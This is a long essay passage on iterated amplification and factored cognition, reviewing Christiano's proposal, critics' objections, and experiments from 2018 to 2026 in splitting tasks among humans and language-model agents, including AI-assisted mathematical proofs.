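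Christiano has some evidence that tiny inputs can be enough. In a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters argue in front of a judge about what is in a picture. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. Their claims get simpler until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images by following the same steps in reverse.

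The game is better evidence that workers could check a description than that they could come up with one. The debaters have seen the whole picture, so the honest one already knows that it shows a cat and which features to mention. In the amplified system, nobody has seen more than a few pixels. The workers would have to combine pixels into edges, edges into ears, and ears into a cat, and they would probably try a great many wrong combinations along the way.

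Saunders became more nervous about the scheme once he realized that Christiano had such small inputs in mind. He had thought of it as an AI learning from humans how to reason, but with small inputs, people first have to figure out how to reason explicitly, and the AI learns from that. He also warned against a kind of double counting. Someone might find the scheme plausible because they imagine people reading whole documents, then become more confident because Christiano thinks it could work, even though Christiano's optimism is mostly about the version with tiny inputs.

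### Relearning French

Christiano's hope that the system can get missing knowledge from its surroundings applies to French too. An ordinary machine translator also starts without any French and learns it from pairs of sentences. An amplified system with a good policy for using such data could relearn the lost skill and store it in a memory as rich as any a rival could have learned.

In this version, the system records its mistakes in a database and consults it when making later decisions. One commenter gave the example of a system that hasn't learned that vases are breakable. It looks up vases, finds nothing, breaks one and gets negative feedback. It then records that vases break, and next time it finds the entry and takes more care.

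The vase is an easy case because the system lacked only one fact. Wei Dai asked about a harder one, in which the system misread a sentence with two possible meanings. Two huge branches of the tree had each estimated how likely one of the meanings was. In a neural network, training would adjust all the connections that contributed to the error. But H doesn't change, and it is hard to tell which of the many small answers caused the mistake. A programmer could check whether each intermediate result made sense, but that requires the feel for language that the workers have lost.

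Christiano said he didn't expect to correct errors in that way. He wants a system with unlimited computing power to use the recorded experience so well that from the start it makes fewer errors than a reinforcement-learning agent. When a commenter worried that consulting all the data at every decision would be too slow, he again replied that the tree itself doesn't have to be efficient.

Wei Dai's main reply was that learning from people outside the system brings back the original problem. If the system shows them large pieces, it may corrupt them and then learn from their corrupted answers. If it shows them small pieces, they can't use what they know, and the system won't get all the information it needs. He was mainly concerned with how the system would learn to understand requests and be helpful, and used translation as an analogy.

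The rejoinder is stronger for those abilities than for translation. People have already published vast numbers of translations, and the system can't corrupt someone who finished a translation years ago. A text may still contain something dangerous, but the workers could count how often two words appear together without anybody reading all of it. No such archive exists of what a particular user would want in a new situation, so the system may have to ask, and then the size of the question matters again. A commenter asked Wei Dai at what size questions become dangerous. Wei Dai's dilemma is decisive only if every question large enough to be useful is also large enough to be dangerous, and nobody has shown that. Christiano accepted that using outside information means weighing benefits against risks. He claimed only to have potentially separated this problem from the problem of training the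 system.

Wei Dai also asked why developers wouldn't train a model on the data directly, if the early workers can do little more than carry out literal-minded instructions. He later suggested that the overseer could train such models and give them to the workers as tools. Christiano said the system could end up working that way, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two approaches. Since Ω depends on which tools H has, a good translation program would raise the ceiling immediately. But much of the system's skill would then come from a model trained in the ordinary way, and the developers would have to make sure that this model was safe too.

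### Brilliant and clueless

An ability is permanently lost only if it can't be split up and the system can't relearn it from anything else. French is therefore unlikely to be permanently lost, although a system might be bad at it for many rounds before it caught up. The ability to understand other people is more likely to be lost. Wei Dai points out that humans partly inherit their expectations about what others value and partly learn them over a lifetime, and that they revise them in ways nobody knows how to write down. A system made of tiny pieces would have to improvise a substitute, which might work much worse.

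Zhu, who took part in the same discussion, gave the example of a very awkward friend who went on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and read from them when he was stuck. Most people have never needed anyone to explain what is wrong with this. It is easy to explain to the friend why he should stop, but much harder to do it in a way that would also keep him from making all the other mistakes of the same kind.

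Christiano agreed that humans have a lot of implicit knowledge, but he thought Zhu was imagining an AI that was "really smart in some ways and implausibly dumb in others". Some of the errors Zhu feared seemed to Christiano worse than those of machine-learning systems in 2018. He also saw no clear reason why an amplified system that had reached human level overall would be worse than people at understanding people. He expected its understanding of people to depend mostly on the model's size and how much of its capacity went into predicting them, rather than on what the early rounds had been like.

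He may be right about systems that have plenty of data about people and can use it well. But if a system has gaps, they may be large. Christiano listed several abilities that might be lost in the translation to machine learning, including negotiating treaties, making laws and anticipating problems five years ahead, and suggested there could be thousands of such risks. Wei Dai answered that a few general methods, such as reasoning about consequences or learning from historical data, could replace most of these abilities. Relying on a few methods makes it easier to get all the abilities right, but if one method works badly, every ability that depends on it will suffer. A system with a gap like that wouldn't be generally superhuman.

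The system could still be far better than any human at other things. In mathematics, for example, workers who see only a few words at a time might eventually prove theorems that no mathematician could, yet miss a joke that any ten-year-old would get. By Christiano's strict ordering, neither the system nor the child would then be at least as good as the other, however many theorems the system had proved.

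## What have experiments in splitting up hard tasks found?

Researchers have tested these ideas since 2018, at first with small puzzles and volunteers and later with language models. A successful experiment is most relevant to the defender's reply if the group did something its members couldn't do alone, worked out for itself how to split the task, and outperformed the best people. Experiments have often met the first condition and sometimes the second. No test of splitting has clearly met the third, although in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

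### Learning without an answer key

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five computational puzzles. One is like following a card through repeated shuffles of a 64-card deck. Each shuffle rearranges the deck in the same way, and the model has to say where a given card will be after up to 63 shuffles.

To find out where the card will be after 40 shuffles, H asks the model where it will be after 20, then asks where a card starting there will be after 20 more. If the number of shuffles is odd, H adds a single shuffle at the end. H can look up what one shuffle does, so H can answer questions about two or three shuffles without help. Once the model has learned those answers, it can help with four to seven shuffles, then with eight to fifteen, and five levels cover every question up to 63 shuffles.

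The model learned all five puzzles without being given the answers to the full questions. A model trained on those answers learned only slightly faster and needed tens of millions of them. Iterated amplification used about twice as much computing per question, but only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H for each puzzle where Christiano and colleagues give a count. If each call took a person one minute, 24,000 calls would take ten weeks of full-time work. At the same speed, ten million answers would take more than 80 years.

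It wasn't obvious that this would work, because the model learns from targets that depend on its own earlier answers. The amplified system gets a 40-shuffle question right only if both of the 20-shuffle answers are right. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time at one level, the system will be right about 96 per cent of the time at the next. Christiano and colleagues found that the system was only slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, and the model still learned the shuffling puzzle.

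But H in these experiments was a program, not a person, and it already contained a correct way to split every question. The paper says plainly that the results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Ordinary software can also solve all five puzzles almost instantly. The experiments show that the training loop can work when somebody already knows how to split the task.

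### Ten minutes each

In late 2018, volunteers solved programming problems in a relay, as part of an experiment that drew on Ought's ideas. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to somebody who hadn't seen any of the earlier work.

One puzzle of this kind is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, including itself. For example, the digits of the cube 41,063,625 can be rearranged to form two other cubes, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125. A player might suggest sorting the digits of every cube and looking for matches. Somebody who has never seen the puzzle could then write the code that sorts the digits, but whoever makes the suggestion has to understand the whole puzzle.

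*Solving math problems by relay* reports that the groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and a few times spending their whole ten-minute turn reading. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Bugs were harder to hand over, because finding one often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

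This is the difficulty Zhu predicted for scientists with ten minutes each. Some players noticed it too, and in at least one document they planned for some people to spend their turn only tidying the notes. The organiser didn't think the experiment showed much, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the trouble. It is still a useful example of how catching up can take all of a worker's time.

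In the discussion of the relay, the organiser described another study, in which each person could pass on only limited information about how to use a tool. People in the study could improve the tool without understanding why it worked. Trying to pass on a theory could even make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. So a chain of people can sometimes arrive at a method that none of them understands. But the people in this study could test the tool, which nobody can easily do with a transit system.

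### Judging a film review without reading it

Ought (2020) asked people to check somebody else's argument, which should be easier than solving a problem. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with narrower claims, and those narrower claims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that seemed to count against each step.

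Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be true given the evidence. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements.

Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When arguments were split into about four steps on average, the judges together accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Their accuracy was 69 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for calling every claim false.

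However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judgements after seeing the results. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies of 59 or 55 per cent. The experiment also didn't show that two-level arguments worked better than one-level arguments, which matters for a scheme that depends on adding levels.

One of the mistakes involved a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and only the full review made it clear that they were immature adults. In another case, a reviewer was glad about a film's artistic treatment of history, but several supporting claims made it seem that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread around the world. The second expert could not point this out, because experts could reply only with quotations and no quotation could show that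 evidence was missing.

The judges did much better with the arguments than without them. But experts who had read the reviews chose how to split each argument, and the judges could do no better than agree with those experts. One person with a few minutes to read the review would probably have done better than all the judges.

### A book in small pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up the task of summarizing a book, which people find slow to do and to judge. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could read 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. That is about 1,500 words, far fewer than a novel contains.

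A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. If each pass makes the text ten times shorter, three passes shrink a 100,000-word novel to 100 words. To train the model, people wrote summaries and chose the better of two attempts by the model. They compared each attempt only with the text the model had been given, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example would otherwise have cost more than 50 times as much.

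The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, which it hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model summaries and each other's from one to seven. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a six, and more than 15 per cent got a five. On average, its summaries were still clearly worse than the ones people wrote.

The model made some of the mistakes that Wei Dai worried about in translation. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Love or resentment can also build up through dozens of small details, each too minor to appear in the summary of its own chapter. None of these details then reach the model that writes the final summary,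 even if together they are what the book is about.

Errors in the early summaries also carried through to the later ones, so summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries from any separate step. More training on the upper levels didn't fix this, as a model trained on the whole tree did no better than one trained only on the beginning of each book.

No single run of GPT-3 could read a novel, so the group of runs did something that none of them could do alone. But a fixed rule divided up the task, and the summaries were worse than those of ordinary readers. Wu and colleagues also left out the final distillation, in which a new model would learn to summarize a whole book directly. That model would have needed to take in far more text at once than theirs could.

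### Christiano's forecast

In 2018, Christiano hoped to see good demonstrations of splitting hard tasks within a year or two. He never planned to reproduce Yudkowsky's example, which involved developing new algorithms. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he said this was far beyond the machine learning of the time, though he thought people could demonstrate things that looked even harder to him.

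The tests from the next two years fell far short. The splitter used for the five puzzles was given its method in advance, the relay teams struggled with problems one programmer could solve, and Ought's judges were unreliable on arguments about a single page of text. Christiano had good reason to say, two years later, that progress had been much slower than he had hoped.

Christiano and his colleagues' 2021 work on book summaries was an advance on the puzzles, because people care about summarizing books and find the summaries hard to judge. But the people and the model still weren't working out how to divide a difficult idea among workers who couldn't understand it. Christiano had accepted that a further delay should count against his view.

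It is less clear how much this evidence should count. A few dozen volunteers can't imitate a tree of a million workers, and they had little time to develop better methods. The forecast may have been wrong mainly about how hard it would be to run a convincing test. Language models later made such tests much easier, because researchers could run as many copies of a model as they could afford.

### A million moves without a mistake

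In an early test, EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* compared two ways of having GPT-3 do nested arithmetic, in which the result of one sum is part of another. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66 per cent of the time when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. Splitting gave a larger relative improvement on the harder problems. Its main weakness was that a single wrong step ruined the answer, so GPT-3 still got most of the harder problems wrong.

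Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, addressed this weakness with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the smaller *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

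When leading models tried to write out all the moves themselves, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more. MAKER used separate runs of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each run received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position. MAKER repeated the runs for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

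Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. If a move needs a two-vote lead to be accepted, the chance is 35 per cent. With a three-vote lead, it is 99.9 per cent. MAKER used a three-vote lead and made no errors.

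This calculation assumes that separate runs make unrelated mistakes, but Meyerson and colleagues found that their mistakes were sometimes related. The first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Very long or badly formatted answers were especially likely to be wrong, so MAKER threw them away. This removed some of the shared mistakes, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

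MAKER is good evidence for Christiano's idea of reliability amplification, at least on questions with a clear right answer. Together, a million workers carried out a very long plan that none of them could have carried out alone. But the researchers gave them both the split and the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, so the experiment couldn't show whether the workers would have thought of the plan themselves. The plan also wasn't hard to find or follow, since models often suggest it when asked and a few lines of code can follow it perfectly.

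### Models that choose their own split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split up the task. Their system keeps a long text outside the model, which at first sees little more than the text's length and opening words. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to other models. This is much like strong HCH, where workers can pass pointers to data they haven't read.

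There are theoretical reasons to expect such a system to solve problems that take very many steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design as a stack of frames, which we can picture as pages. When the model calls itself, it starts a new page that contains only the sub-question. When it has an answer, it copies the answer onto the page below and discards the current one. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model working this way can solve problems whose number of steps grows exponentially with the space on one page. A model that had to keep all its work in view would need exponentially more space. As with Hubinger's similar result for plain HCH, the model still has to find a suitable way to split the problem.

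The largest gains came on a test that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs. The whole list fit in GPT-5's context window, but the model scored only 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. It scored 58 when it could send pieces to a smaller model, and 76 with three levels of calls. Splitting the work raised the average cost per question from 16 cents to between 33 and 39 cents.

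Splitting was responsible for only part of this. A version that could write code but not call other models scored 44 on the same test. On another test, which involved searching 1,000 documents, it scored 88, compared with 91 when it could make calls. An ordinary coding agent scored 94 once it could open the documents as files. So for searching a large collection, the useful step was keeping the text outside the model. Calls to other models mattered more when the system had to understand nearly every line.

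More levels could also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, another model that Zhang and colleagues tested, scored 66 on questions about computer code without calls and 44 with three levels of calls. It often made programming errors, and deeper calls gave it more chances to make them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried problems with many connected parts, from the LongCoT-mini benchmark. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive system that chose how to split the problems, and then with hints about how to split them. The table gives the percentage solved.

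| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, own split | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the system did far better than the model alone without being told how to split any task. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of a group finding its own way to do what one member mostly couldn't. In mathematics and computer science, though, the system scored about three-quarters lower than the model alone, and the hints raised its score to slightly above the model's. Since the system could handle the pieces once it had the hints, its main problem there must have been finding the split, which is roughly what Wentworth would have predicted.

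A model can get better at this with training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model working recursively, and its scores rose by a median of 28 per cent on four tests from other areas. That supports the hope that a model can learn H's part from relatively few examples. But Qwen3-8B was trained on a stronger model's work, while in iterated amplification the examples have to come from the model's own amplified work.

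### One model with the same budget

Ten runs of a model use more computing than one, so a group may do better only because it does more work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one model working alone with five arrangements in which several models worked together, giving each the same total number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The questions required chaining several facts together, such as finding where the wife of a film's director was born.

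The single model came first or was statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any arrangement to reason usefully. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39 per cent across the tests, while the arrangement most like an amplification tree, in which a planner gives separate subtasks to different workers, averaged 34 per cent. Part of the problem may be that splitting 500 tokens among several workers leaves each with very few.

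Tran and Kiela also give a general argument. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model can see, and *M* the messages that workers write on the basis of *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can leave information out, but they can't add any that wasn't in *C*. A single model could always write the same messages to itself and answer from those, so in principle it never does worse.

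But this assumes that the model makes perfect use of its whole input. Tran and Kiela expect splitting to become competitive when the input is so long or cluttered that a single model stops using all of it reliably. For example, GPT-5 failed to compare all the pairs in a list that fit in its context window.

The argument also assumes that one model can see all the evidence. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) imagines three agents who each hold a random 0 or 1 and need to know whether the total is odd. They need all three numbers, because any two give no information about the answer. Agents with separate evidence can therefore gain a great deal from talking, but they may fail to. In an experiment that divided the evidence among language models, the models did worse than random guessing on four-option questions, even after debating.

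Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine studies of groups of models to see what the groups had been compared with. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and five agents who discussed the question were right 71.5 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote among the agents' first answers, before the discussion, was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Across the audit, groups scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models that could also answer several times or use a similar budget.

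A simple model shows how discussion can reduce accuracy. Suppose that in each round, 30 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The two effects balance when 75 per cent are right. A group that starts at 60 per cent will rise to 66 after one round, while a group that starts at 90 will fall to 84. Both approach 75 per cent with more rounds. Real agents won't switch at constant rates, but there is no general reason to expect each extra round to help.

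These results are less damaging to iterated amplification than they look, because Christiano never required the tree to be efficient. The amplified system only has to do better than one run of the current model. A vote among five answers does that, so it counts as a successful amplification step, and a new model could learn to give the winning answer directly.

A vote can pick only an answer that some of the runs have already given, so once the new model gives that answer nearly every time, further votes won't improve it. To keep improving, the system needs splitting to produce answers that repeated attempts would not. Comparing the two at equal compute therefore matters even for a scheme that can waste compute. In these experiments, splitting has done better in such comparisons mainly when there was too much to read or keep track of at once. It has not yet done so by producing an idea that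 the model couldn't have reached alone.

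## Does training by imitation and search carry a system past human ability?

A group of models can outperform a single model without having any better ideas, and voting among them soon stops helping. Iterated amplification is supposed to get further by training a new model on each improvement. A loop of this kind has already far surpassed people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), it took three days to invent advanced strategies that human players had not discovered in thousands of years.

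### How AlphaGo Zero improves

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Their program learned from its own search instead.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and estimates how promising each move is and which player will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search. Each step follows a promising line of play to a new position, estimates who would win from there, and uses the estimate to update the score of every move along the line. Moves with good scores get more of the later steps.

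This search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked without searching. The network is then trained to predict the search's choice and who wins when the program plays both sides. With the improved network, the same 1,600 steps find even better moves, which become the new training targets. Researchers call this pattern *expert iteration* because the network repeatedly learns to copy a slower expert, the search, which itself uses the network. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017, Christiano treats it as a proof of concept for iterated amplification. The search serves as the amplification step and the training as the distillation step.

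We can follow every step in a much simpler game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose a program starts with only the rules and can search one move ahead. In the first round, it finds that it can win from a pile of one or two by taking everything, and it stores this result. In the second, it finds that three stones is a lost position, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. In the third, it finds that it can win from four or five by leaving three.

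By round 67, the program has learned to take one stone from a pile of 100, though it has never searched more than one move ahead. Without memorised results, it would have to search about 5.7 × 10²⁰ possible games from that pile. So repeated search and imitation can reach a strategy that was not in the program at the start, that its programmers did not know then, and that a single round of its search could never have found.

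### An outside measure of success

Yudkowsky's objection to the comparison is that amplification has nothing like the rules of Go, which determine who has won. It could therefore stall like the Go network he imagined, which had only its own evaluations to learn from.

The game with the stones shows how badly this can go. Suppose the program never finishes a game and starts by wrongly rating two stones as a loss for the player to move, while correctly rating one stone as a win. Looking one move ahead, it rates three and four as wins, because the player can leave two, and five as a loss. After enough rounds, it rates taking two stones from a pile of 100 as the winning move, though that would let a good opponent win. Its ratings are all consistent with one another, and further rounds only extend the mistake to larger piles, but a single game played to the end could reveal it.

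In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner similarly argued that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which stops the network's predictions from losing touch with reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments with computational puzzles.

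Another commenter asked whether amplification is grounded too, since some people at the bottom of the tree have to answer without an assistant. Steiner agreed that the training data is grounded in this way. But a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players choose their moves at random, so the search gets outside information that an amplified question-answerer doesn't.

The unaided human answers take the place of the rules, but they are only as reliable as the human. Somebody who knows that taking the last stone wins and can reason one move ahead could train an assistant to play perfectly, but a mistake about two stones could make the assistant confidently wrong about 100. For a transit system or an economic policy, nobody knows which basic judgements are mistaken. Iterated amplification therefore depends on Christiano's hope that people eventually converge on good enough answers,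 as a Go system depends on the rules.

Developers can add an outside measure wherever one exists. H's tools could include a Go board, a program that checks proofs, or a laboratory, and the amplified system could then learn from the results as any other system would. This would help least with the questions iterated amplification was designed for, whose results are hard to measure or take decades to arrive.

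### What the copies lose

Even with a good measure, each new model is an imperfect copy. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that AlphaGo Zero can improve only because its search gains more than retraining loses. The search also finds some of the network's mistakes. If the network rates a bad position too highly, the search explores that position further and finds that the ones that follow are worse than expected. Training can then correct the rating. Mennen thinks iterated amplification should likewise aim for distillation to do only damage that the next round of amplification can repair.

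Suppose, for illustration, that each round of distillation makes another 2 per cent of the answers wrong. If amplification repairs none of these errors, half of the answers will be wrong after 25 rounds. If it repairs half of the existing errors each round, the error rate will never exceed 4 per cent. But amplification can't repair an error that everyone in the tree shares, like the belief about two stones.

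Yudkowsky doubts that developers could make good enough copies of people. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that imitating something exactly is generally harder than outperforming it, because a perfect imitator needs all of the original's abilities as well as its own. For example, he thinks it would be harder to build a Go player that a scholar couldn't tell apart from Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than to build one that could beat him. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

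By this argument, a model that could pass for a person under any test would probably have to be smarter than anyone on Earth. The scheme would then need some other kind of training to produce a superhuman AI before its first round. Later models would have even more to learn, because they would have to imitate whole groups of people working together. Developers could settle for a cruder imitation, but Yudkowsky worries that it would have to be so crude that it was no longer very intelligent, or no longer much like a human.

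Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He expects the copies to "mess up all over the place", and wants to keep their much lower intelligence from making them harmful (whether an inexact copy might have hidden side effects is a separate problem). Amplification would then also have to make up for their lack of competence.

That reply is reasonable, since AlphaGo Zero's network didn't have to match its search exactly either. But it makes the scheme depend more on how much each round of amplification gains. In Go, 1,600 steps of search improve greatly and reliably on the move the network would choose without search. The experiments in splitting up tasks have found gains that vary widely by task, and sometimes losses.

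### How much inefficiency is too much?

Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown in the finished AI would almost certainly doom the scheme. A competitor with the same computers could then run ten AIs for every one of yours. His standard is stricter than that of Yudkowsky, who said he would begin to be interested if the slowdown were more like 20 to 1 than a million to 1.

The figure of a million came from a proposal that Yudkowsky remembered Christiano making. Developers would train a million models to predict what people would do, in the hope that at least one had accurate prediction as its only goal. Whenever the models' predictions differed enough, the developers would ask a real person and discard the models that had not predicted faithfully. Yudkowsky estimated that this could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. That is about 38,000 years of human thought,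 or two weeks' work for a million people.

Christiano replied that a small, fixed number of samples for each bad model would probably be enough, and that there were ways to avoid running a million models separately. But he had offered the idea only as one possible approach, and had since become quite pessimistic about it. He now put more hope in verifying how models behave and understanding what happens inside them.

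These safeguards could also slow development. In the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a commenter called Ofer tried to estimate the delay from using only training methods that people could trust. Ofer gave a 5 per cent chance that OpenAI could use iterated amplification to build an aligned, generally capable AI in at most twice the time it would need to build a generally capable AI as fast as possible. The estimate rose to 30 per cent for ten times as long and 60 per cent for 100 times.

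These are one person's guesses about how long the AI takes to build, but the reasoning behind them also applies to how fast it runs. A developer who can search every possible design will probably find something better than one who can search only the designs that people can trust. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017, he had estimated that there was perhaps as much as a 50 per cent chance that his basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as good as the best of their kind.

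### Finding a proof and checking one

In 2026, AI systems found proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

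Alpöge chose the starting point, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes him as saying he "guided us to the right situation" before Claude "began to leave me in awe".

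This result came closer than any before it to what the defender of iterated amplification predicts. The AI found a way to finish the problem when neither the person working on it nor other experts had seen one. In August, Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how it made progress on a related problem. TechSpot reported that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said at the time that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis itself. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

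So experts' failure to think of a method was poor evidence that an AI couldn't find one. But we can't conclude that no human could have found one, because a human may already have proved the hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft of a proof without any help from AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it to see whether it is correct.

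Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to the magazine, no human had thought of the method. But experts understood it well enough to suggest that it might have further uses, which suggests that it was not beyond human conception.

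Some of the year's other famous results involved no new strategy. In September, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used 29,500 intermediate theorems, but they followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Anthropic says the novelty was in the checking. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

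Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes a similar project. Axiom Math had its agents translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Its staff imposed only a loose hierarchy, and the agents found their own tasks and worked in parallel. The agents in both projects were checking mathematics that people had already worked out, so the projects are more useful as evidence about dividing up work than about exceeding human ability.

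### A tree ten levels deep

The most informative project for iterated amplification may be a repeat of the work on Fermat. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced another checked proof in 28.7 hours. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the usual route and 47 lemmas that the earlier project had already proved. No researcher directed them, and they had to decide how to organise the work.

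The Russian technology site iXBT gives more detail in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026). In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five tables in a shared database to track tasks, plans and finished work. It gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes, the helpers had proved three statements and judged 47 too hard for the time available, so the lead moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. They proved all ten in about 70 minutes and then returned to the hard ones.

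The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1 per cent. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours.

This looks a lot like strong HCH, because copies of one model shared a memory, handed one another smaller and smaller pieces of a task, and finished it even though one of them had thought it almost hopeless. They also worked out most of how to divide the task themselves, which the 2018 puzzles and the million-move Towers of Hanoi run did not test.

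In the September project, though, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. They were copies of one model with a common goal, so Wentworth seems to be right that shared aims don't prevent such failures. The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. It has what DAPLab (2026) calls a unified tree of mathematical statements, where any agent could look up which pieces still needed a proof. By November, the lead agent could set up a simpler system of its own.

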